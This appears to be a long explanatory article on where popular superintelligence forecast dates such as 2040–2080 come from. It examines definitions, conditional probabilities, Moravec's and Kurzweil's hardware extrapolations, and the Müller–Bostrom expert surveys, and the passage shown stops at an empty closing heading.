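# Forecast dates for superintelligence: where dates such as 2040 to 2080 come from and how far they can be trusted

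## What the forecast dates refer to

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. People have been guessing at its arrival date since at least the 1960s, and popular articles now often say that experts expect it between about 2040 and 2080. Such ranges combine dates for different events, and most of the experts were asked about human-level AI, which would be less capable than superintelligence.

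### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, also commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ on which people, which work and at what cost. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, required only a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. The panel survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human costs to employ. The largest surveys of AI researchers instead use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI),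 which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

A forecast date can shift by decades depending on the threshold used. According to the journalist Harsh Shivam in *AI singularity explained*, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived. Within two months, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median year of 2050 (with a condition explained below). Huang and the panel may disagree about the technology, but at least part of the gap is probably due to their using different thresholds.

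*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the definition of AGI used in a question on the forecasting website Metaculus is both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which is lagging, so an AI that could already do remote office jobs might not meet it. But it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a different AI might meet it and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

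Definitions of superintelligence also vary. Chalmers defined it as AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, and he used a separate term, AI+, for AI that is merely more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a ban, refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, replaces "essentially all" with "most" and omits "significantly". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from US Congress members Sanders and Casar, sets a still lower bar. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so superintelligence could arrive at the same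 time as human-level AI.

### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The usual reason for expecting one milestone to follow the other comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI.

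The argument gives an order of events and no timetable. Everything depends on how long each round of design takes, and on whether each machine actually does what it is capable of. Chalmers describes the fastest version. Suppose that two years of work by human-level AI designers always yields machines that run twice as fast. The new designers then need only one calendar year for the same work, the next ones six months, and so on:

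2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, speed would be infinite. Chalmers says this is physically impossible, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit, so a large jump could still happen in a short time. If each generation of machines needed ten years to produce the next, the same logic would hold, but the explosion would take most of a lifetime.

"Singularity" is the loosest of the terms. It usually means a point at which technological change, driven by superintelligence, becomes too fast to predict or control. Chalmers found three uses of it. In the loose sense, ever faster change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity, as in the sum above. His own sense lies between them and is the same as Good's intelligence explosion. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did much to popularize the term.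 In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used it for the point where "our models must be discarded" because something more intelligent than humans is driving events. Besides AI, he allowed for computer networks that "wake up", people joined closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain, so his forecast dates are not strictly dates for machine superintelligence.

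The meaning of "singularity" shifted again in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk both said in July that the singularity had arrived. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) that the world was evidently in the early stages of the singularity. The scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of the chief executives making such claims had defined the term, as The Week reported in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. These claims neither refute the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity nor confirm it early, because he meant a merging of human and machine intelligence.

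To illustrate what enthusiasts expected, Chalmers's paper lists four predictions: Good's of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge's of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's of a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil's of human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers names the event each time, but a hurried reader who notices only the dates could mistake these for four guesses about when the same event will happen.

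Chalmers allowed decades for the step from human-level AI to AI+ and decades more for the step to superintelligence. He thought "within years" was also a reasonable guess, and noted that some people would say days for the last step. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 tended to expect a slow transition. Their median estimate was a 10 percent chance of AI vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and a 60 percent chance after thirty years. If they are right, a date for HLMI could easily be a decade or two too early for superintelligence.

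Popular writing tends to ignore the gap between AGI and superintelligence. The research firm AIMultiple presents a chart of survey results as "the anticipated year of the singularity", then describes the results as a 50 percent probability of AGI between 2040 and 2061, with superintelligence perhaps following "within a few decades". Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, a news report on AIMultiple's analysis, uses "singularity" and "AGI" for the same prediction and describes AGI as having superhuman intelligence. Keeping 2040 as the start and adding two decades to 2061 gives a range of roughly 2040 to 2080. If the popular range arose this way, it starts with a date for AGI and ends with a date for superintelligence.

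### Reading a probability curve

A forecast of when something will happen is a curve rather than a single date if the forecaster is unsure. For each year, the curve gives the chance that the thing will have happened by then. The middle column below shows invented answers that a forecaster might give a pollster who asked about human-level AI in 2026.

| By the end of | Chance that it has arrived | Chance that it has arrived, if it comes by 2100 |
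|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 10% |
| 2040 | 32% | 40% |
| 2045 | 40% | 50% |
| 2055 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2080 | 72% | 90% |
| 2100 | 80% | 100% |

The middle column reaches 50 percent in 2055, which makes 2055 her median year. She thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by then as it is to arrive later or never. Her 10 percent year, by which she sees a one-in-ten chance of arrival, is about 2031. She has no 90 percent year this century, because she leaves a one-in-five chance that human-level AI will not have arrived by 2100.

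A newspaper could fairly report the same opinion in three ways: that this forecaster thinks human-level AI is possible by 2031, that she expects it around 2055, or that she is far from sure it will arrive by 2080. A date such as "by 2045" therefore means little without a probability. She gives human-level AI a 40 percent chance of arriving by then, but another person might use the same words to mean 5 percent or 95 percent.

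Forecasters differ in how fully they state the probabilities behind their dates. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century was "more probable than not", which means a probability above 50 percent by the end of 2000. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, but he did not say how unlikely he thought each outcome was. If he gave each a one-in-ten chance, he was 80 percent confident in his window; if he gave each a one-in-four chance, he was only 50 percent confident. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute says leading AI experts believe that superintelligence is less than ten years away, but it gives no probability.

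To get an aggregate forecast from their survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. The median year of the average may not match any individual researcher's view. Suppose one expert is certain that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain that it will not arrive before 2100. Their average curve jumps to 50 percent in 2030 and stays there for seventy years, though neither expert thinks the chances are even. An aggregate of "50 percent by 2047" therefore does not mean that half the experts expect the event by 2047, or that they agree on the year.

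### Conditions hidden in a date

The right-hand column of the table comes from the same forecaster. It answers a different question: if human-level AI does arrive by 2100, when? To get it, divide each figure in the middle column by her 80 percent chance that it arrives by 2100 at all:

chance by year *t*, given arrival by 2100 = (chance by year *t*) ÷ (chance by 2100)

Statisticians call the result a conditional forecast and the middle column an unconditional forecast. Her median year moves from 2055 to 2045, and she now has a 90 percent year, 2080, even though her beliefs haven't changed. The conditional forecast leaves out the futures in which superintelligence never arrives, so its dates are always earlier. The more a forecaster doubts that it will ever arrive, the earlier these dates are compared with her unconditional ones.

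In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, though these figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately. The unconditional median is therefore somewhere in the later 2050s. The institute's heading over the result gives 2050 as the median forecast without mentioning the condition, so a reader who reads only the heading will think the panel put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 50 percent.

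Other conditions rule out events that would stop or delay the work. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume, when forecasting HLMI, that human science continues "without major negative disruption". Chalmers qualified every step of his argument with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters such as nuclear war, a lack of will to build the AI, or deliberate prevention. These assumptions are sensible for estimating how hard the technical problem is, but they exclude wars and bans, so someone who thinks either is likely should expect a later date than the survey reports.

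Forecast dates also differ in whether they refer to what someone could build or to what people use. The HLMI question includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to, so a feasible system need not exist yet. Vinge made a similar distinction when he predicted that the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale at a limited price, which comes later than feasibility but doesn't require widespread use. A firm might then need years to reorganize its work around such a system. Most of the published dates are for something earlier than this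 reorganization, which is the stage that matters to someone who wants to know when their own job will change.

### Where the dates come from

Nearly all forecast dates for superintelligence come from futurist books, surveys or models. Futurist books extend past trends, above all the growth of computing power, until they reach some estimate of what a human brain can do. Surveys collect probabilities from AI researchers or experienced forecasters and combine them. Models calculate a date from estimates of how much computing power advanced AI would need, or of how much AI can speed up AI research.

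A date from a book reflects one author's argument, and a survey date reflects the opinions of the people who replied. A model's date is only as reliable as the numbers someone put into it. When an article says that "experts" expect superintelligence between 2040 and 2080, it implies that the years come from surveys, whether or not they do. The question is whether that range is based on a consensus among experts, on futurist literature, or on one of these presented as the other.

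## How futurist books calculate a date

Most of the dates in futurist books come from the same short calculation. The author estimates how much computing a human brain does, works out how much computing a fixed sum of money buys today, and assumes that this amount will keep doubling at some pace. The forecast date is the year when that sum will buy as much computing as a brain does.

### The crossover formula

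In symbols, the calculation is:

T = T₀ + d × log₂(B ÷ C₀)

B is the brain's computing capacity in operations per second, C₀ is the capacity the fixed sum buys in the starting year T₀, and d is the number of years per doubling. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from C₀ to B. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the fixed sum bought 10¹⁰ (ten billion) operations per second in 2005.

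| Brain's capacity (B) | Years per doubling (d) | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.1 | 19.9 | about 2027 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.1 | 29.9 | about 2038 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2 | 19.9 | about 2045 |

Raising the estimate of the brain's computing power a thousandfold delays the date by eleven years, while raising the doubling time from 1.1 years to two delays it by eighteen. The date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so a tenfold error shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the whole interval proportionally.

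Kurzweil has argued that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move his date relatively little, because the date depends on the logarithm of that estimate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that if the estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and that a factor of a billion would delay it by about 21 years. A factor of a billion is about thirty doublings, so he was assuming one every eight months or so. At two years per doubling, the same error would delay the singularity by about sixty years.

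The formula gives a date for affordable hardware. It does not show whether anyone will know how to program that hardware by then, and the authors handle that question differently.

### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was comparing brains with computers by the early 1970s. He based his later estimates on the retina because he could compare its work with that of robot vision programs. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives the arithmetic he used for *Robot* (1999). The retina checks about a million points for edges and motion ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

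This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec checked his estimate against chess. By his measure, the computer Deep Blue had about one-thirtieth of a human brain's power when it reached world champion level in 1997, and he thought it plausible that the champion Garry Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. The check is weak because one-third or one three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

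Moravec has been unusually open about how his dates changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second, and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon program could build a machine that fast in about ten years. In an early paper, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he projected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo project and hoped for a supercomputer in about twenty years, if someone spent as much on it as the weapons laboratories spent on theirs. In *Mind Children* (1988) he raised the estimate to 10¹³ and predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In *Robot* he raised it to 10¹⁴ and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach it by about 2030.

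Between the two books, the computing power that a dollar had to buy rose a hundredfold, but the date hardly changed. Moravec attributes this to new data showing that computing costs were falling faster than before. He may well be right, but that means two revisions happened to cancel out, so the steady date isn't evidence that he had measured anything more accurately.

Moravec (1998) expected software to follow hardware, arguing in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. As evidence, he noted that the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because budgets per machine shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. The economist Robin Hanson doubted this argument and asked in Hanson and Moravec (1998) whether progress depended on the median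 researcher's computer. If so, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Hanson's question points to an assumption in the formula, that the sum of money is fixed. If the money for each project grows or shrinks, the date moves even when the price of computing stays on trend.

### Vinge's window

Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 largely on Moravec's hardware trend and published no calculation of his own. Because he expected the software to be tricky, he thought machines would become self-aware only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

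Vinge's essay records how far informed people disagreed about B. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually assume, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. Closing a thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, and closing a ten-billionfold gap takes about 33. With doubling times between 1.1 and two years, the workshop's opinions imply dates for hardware parity from about 2003 to 2058, not counting any extra time needed to write the software.

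The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same method to superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gave a reason to expect the doublings to continue and even speed up, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that progress is exponential because each generation of a technology supplies the tools for designing the next. Success then attracts more money, which raises the growth rate. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, but in his view engineers have switched to another by then.

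His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) supports this with a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of the chart. The earlier machines were electromechanical calculators and computers built from relays, vacuum tubes or separate transistors. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

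The essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount of money spent on computing. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows in proportion to the total computing in use:

V = C₁ × W and dW/dt = C₂ × N × V

If N is constant, V grows exponentially. If N also grows exponentially, the growth rate of V keeps rising, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The model has no term for ideas becoming harder to find, so in the model twice as much computing always produces new knowledge twice as fast. A reader who doubts that assumption has no reason to accept the predicted acceleration.

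He then fitted a curve to the twentieth-century data:

operations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

If the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per second per connection), the curve shows $1,000 buying the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race, around 2049. The curve's doubling time falls from 14 months in 2000 to eight months by 2049, and this acceleration affects the second date far more than the first. If computing power kept doubling every 14 months, the date for one brain would move only to about 2028, but the date for the human race would move to about 2068.

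Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, yet his date is earlier, partly because they count different things. Moravec counts ordinary computer instructions, while Kurzweil counts simple calculations at neural connections, which he says cost less by a factor of at least 100. The writer Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, calls the matching of neurons to transistors a "very crude comparison", and the choice of unit is one reason it is crude.

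### How Kurzweil gets 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's two famous dates come from separate calculations. He gets human-level AI by 2029 from the crossover formula, with time added for software. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) already predicted that $4,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in 2019, and that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person in conversation.

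For his 2005 book, Kurzweil lowered the estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁶. His main projection was that personal computers would reach that level in 2025, but he moved the date up to about 2020 by counting specialized chips and the idle time of computers on the internet. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) reasons that brain scanners were doubling their resolution roughly every year, so scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and could build human-level AI by the end of that decade.

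The 2045 date does not depend on what any single machine can do. It compares the computing hardware that the world makes in a year with all human brains together. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the steps in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ operations per second.
2. By 2030 the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion purchases of $1,000.
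3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷ operations per second. A year's production will then be at least 10²⁶, equal to the human race.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. A year's production will then be 10³⁵, a billion times the human race.

Kurzweil decided that machines matching human intelligence in the early 2030s would not be a profound enough change to count as the singularity, but that a billionfold advantage would be. AI Impacts found no reason for choosing that threshold, or for thinking that the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. The same reasoning with a lower threshold would have given an earlier date.

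The last step also needs extremely fast growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings. If the early 2030s means 2032, they have to happen within thirteen years, or one every five months. Kurzweil thought specialized chips and shared computers might raise the starting figure to 10²⁰, but that would still require a doubling every eight months.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation, and that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity". That increase amounts to about 13.5 doublings in some eighteen years, or one every 16 months, which is slower than he projected earlier. His 2001 curve rises about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In 2001 he also stressed that his data did not form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because growth was speeding up, but the chart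 in the 2024 book shows what he calls a roughly straight line. If the figures for the early 2030s prove correct and computing per dollar then doubles every 16 months, it will reach the billionfold threshold between about 2059 and 2072.

The event Kurzweil predicts for 2045 has also changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil, quotes him as expecting people to multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by then through merging with AI. On the cover of his 2024 book, the increase is a millionfold, which is ten doublings fewer, but the year is still 2045. According to the same cover, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, so quoting 2045 as Kurzweil's date for superintelligence puts it at least five years too late.

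### Whether software keeps up

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software step in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that running existing programs faster won't produce that software. AI Impacts, in its summary *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists the three routes they considered: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively. They expected progress to slow instead, because of a "complexity brake": the more closely scientists study the brain, the more complicated they find it.

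A week later, Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He had a point, because he had never claimed that hardware was enough, and even the 2001 essay calls it "necessary but not sufficient". In the book, he argued that brain scans, databases and models of brain regions were all improving exponentially. But doubling a scanner's resolution does not double our understanding of the brain, and AI Impacts notes that he never converted the progress in software into years. The ten years or so that he allowed for software are therefore a guess, unlike the hardware date, which he calculated.

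Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that understanding isn't necessary, because people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand.

Vinge himself raised the software problem in comments from 2003, printed with his essay in *Technological Singularity* (2013). He kept the window of 2005 to 2030 but called software complexity the strongest argument against a singularity. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If so, hardware that doubles every year would improve software by the same small amount each year, and there would be no explosion. He suggested watching progress on large software projects and the use of ideas from biology in massively parallel systems.

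Allen and Greaves were right that brain science would not advance on schedule, but AI developers turned out not to need it. They later succeeded mainly by building from scratch, training large artificial neural networks, which borrow loosely from biology, on enormous amounts of text and other data.

### Whether the exponential continues

The physicist and futurist Theodore Modis argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens at a ceiling. He calculates that a real process reaches Kurzweil's "knee", the stage at which growth begins to look explosive, at no more than about 13 percent of its ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that growth after the knee can continue by only about another factor of ten.

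This is hard to settle from data because the early part of an S-curve is nearly identical to an exponential. When a process has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). At 13 percent of the ceiling, the exponential is about 15 percent higher, and the process still has nearly eightfold growth to come. At one percent, the exponential is one percent higher, with hundredfold growth to come. Neither gap would be visible on a chart that covers many powers of ten. Past data can therefore be fully consistent with a ceiling without indicating where it is.

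Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology has taken over every time and that the physical limits on computing are too far off to matter this century. Four such transitions are decent evidence that growth will continue, but much weaker evidence that the next one will come on time, which a forecast date requires. If the knee came in 2005, when Kurzweil published his book, computing per dollar has already outgrown Modis's prediction, rising by four orders of magnitude since then.

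Modis has a stronger case on change in general. He compiled a list of milestones in the history of the universe from thirteen sources, one of them himself, and one of the long historical charts that Kurzweil's supporters use is based on it. Kurzweil saw acceleration in such charts. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis fitted an S-curve to his list and found that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he adds that new milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018 if the trend were exponential, but none did. Based on his S-curve, the next one is due around 2033 and could be a cluster of advances in AI and other fields.

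It is hard to give either reading much weight, because both depend on someone's judgment of what counts as a milestone. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so a list may give the personal computer and the internet separate entries but cover thousands of years of early farming with one. Such a list shows acceleration whether or not there was any. Modis's view that nothing since 2000 qualifies is also a judgment, and someone else might count the recent advances in AI.

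Selection is less of a problem for the computing charts. Kurzweil picked 49 "famous" machines, which are probably better than typical ones, but their speed and price can be measured. Moravec plotted 150 computers and also found the doubling time shrinking, from two years in the 1950s to one year in the late 1990s. Computing clearly became vastly cheaper, but the assumption that the doubling time would keep shrinking was doubtful.

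### What later progress bore out

Moravec and Kurzweil were right about the importance of computing power when many AI researchers thought otherwise. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, believed existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Since the early 2010s, much of the progress in AI has come from training larger networks on more computing power. Kurzweil also came close to describing today's language models. His 2001 essay predicts that computers will learn to read in the 2010s and then go through "all of the world's literature". But he treated this as a secondary route and called copying the brain the most compelling one.

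The books base their dates on when a $1,000 or $10,000 computer will match the brain's computing power, but companies have built advanced AI in data centers that cost billions of dollars. This higher spending makes the books' dates too late. Something like Hanson's thought experiment has happened, with a few laboratories holding a large share of the world's computing power. The books also count only the computing needed to run a mind, which makes their dates too early because training one takes much more. Later models include an estimate for training. If AI does reach human level around 2030, the reason will not be that a home computer matched the brain.

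### One author's argument as evidence

One advantage of a book of this kind over an expert's bare opinion is that the reader can see the argument and change the numbers. Kurzweil gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second as the likely range for the brain and 10¹⁹ as an upper bound. With the starting point in the table above and doubling times between 1.1 and two years, the hardware dates range from about 2020 to 2065.

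The books seldom report a spread like that. *Googling the Future*, a commentary on the 2005 book, says Kurzweil writes that things "will" happen, never that they may. *The Singularity Myth*, by Modis, complains that Kurzweil neglects to estimate his uncertainties. His 2045 is therefore another date without a probability. He cites his past predictions in support, but scorers disagree about how good that record is. Some critics suspect futurists of choosing dates they could live to see.

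Several authors reached similar dates, but their forecasts are closer to one argument repeated than to independent opinions, because Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec and all of them extended much the same curve. None of them asked other researchers what they thought, although Vinge reported briefly on the workshop.

Most of the dates in these books also fall before the popular range of 2040 to 2080. Moravec, Vinge and Bostrom all put their events at or before the early 2030s, and so does Kurzweil for human-level AI. Only his merger of humans and machines falls after 2040. Futurist books may have popularized 2045, but the later dates in the range must come from elsewhere.

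## The 2012–2013 survey that asked about superintelligence

The later dates in the popular range probably come from surveys. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, asked AI experts when they expected HLMI and how soon superintelligence would follow. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) summarized the answers as an even chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050, a nine in ten chance by 2075, and superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. Adding 30 years to 2050 gives 2080.

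### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom sent the same online questionnaire to four groups.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI: participants in two conferences on AGI in December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
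| TOP100: the most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% |

The groups differed in background and outlook. The PT-AI participants were mostly theorists, and many distrusted claims that AI progress would be easy. Most people at the AGI conferences did technical work and thought the field should return to its original goal of general intelligence. The Greek association admits only published researchers. The TOP100 group was mostly technical and older than the average academic, and it included many Americans.

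The AGI group received a fifth of the invitations but sent 42 percent of the replies, so the people keenest on general AI had the most influence on the combined result. They also knew who was asking, since Müller and Bostrom had organized one of the group's two conferences and hosted the other. The 170 replies probably came from slightly fewer than 170 people, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each.

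People who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea may not bother to answer a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other skeptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups who had not replied, and pressed them by email. Three replied. The two from the TOP100 group expected HLMI earlier than their group had, while the one from PT-AI put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that skeptics had stayed away. But the other 25 still did not answer, and anyone who objected as strongly as Dreyfus is probably among them.

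### The questions and the answers

Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence" because they thought these would put some people off or suggest a particular camp. They defined HLMI as a machine able to work in "most human professions" no worse than an ordinary person would. This is a much lower bar than in the later surveys, where machines must outdo human workers at every task. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that "most professions" was ambiguous, because it could mean either most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

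The first question asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make people think about what HLMI would involve before they put a date on it. Respondents could tick as many approaches as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent, and only 40 percent ticked artificial neural networks, the approach behind most of the progress since then.

Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI, assuming no major disruption to science, as in the later surveys. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". They were then told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and estimated how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty years of HLMI, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". That is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence,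 though "most professions" covers less than virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | HLMI: 10% year | HLMI: 50% year | HLMI: 90% year | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
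| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The combined median for the 50 percent year is 2040, the same as the AGI group's. Without that group, it would be between 2048 and 2050, because the median of several groups combined always lies between the lowest and highest of their medians. "Around 2040 to 2050" therefore mostly reflects a gap between the AGI conferences and everyone else. The AGI group also raised the combined chance of superintelligence within thirty years, which would fall from 75 percent to between 50 and 60 percent without it.

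Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of these medians. Seven respondents chose "never" for the 50 percent year, too few to matter much, but 28 chose it for the 90 percent year. If "never" counted as later than any date, the combined median for the 90 percent year would be later than 2075, because it would fall about 60 percent of the way through the named years, ordered from earliest to latest.

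The choice of average matters even more. The mean year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance was 2081, four decades after the median. The mean was so much later because a few people named very distant years, while nobody could name one before 2012. The median is the better summary here, but someone using the mean could have reported that experts expect human-level AI in 2081.

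### Rebuilding the range from 2040 to 2080

The range of 2040 to 2080 for superintelligence is a reconstruction from Müller and Bostrom's figures, though they did not give this range. It starts in 2040 because their range for HLMI does, which assumes that superintelligence arrives together with HLMI. The 2080 date comes from adding thirty years to the end of their HLMI range, on the assumption that superintelligence takes the full thirty years to follow. The median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would come within two years of HLMI, so 2040 is a date for HLMI rather than for superintelligence.

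The years 2040 and 2080 also appear in an older, smaller poll. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 replies at a machine intelligence conference in January 2011. They asked about machines that could replace humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", a stricter standard than Bostrom used a year later. Among people who gave a date, the median year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of such machines was 2050. A quarter of the answers were 2040 or earlier, and a quarter were 2080 or later. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* summarizes this as a 50 percent chance "around 2040-2080".

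That range is the same as the popular one, but it is for human-level AI and covers only the middle half of the answers from a few dozen people. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* suggests that the respondents probably expected AI sooner than comparable experts, because a conference on the effects of AI attracts people who think those effects are coming soon. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves called the poll informal and advised taking it with "a large grain of salt".

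The popular range could have come from either of these surveys, or from AIMultiple's figures.

### Why the dates cannot simply be added

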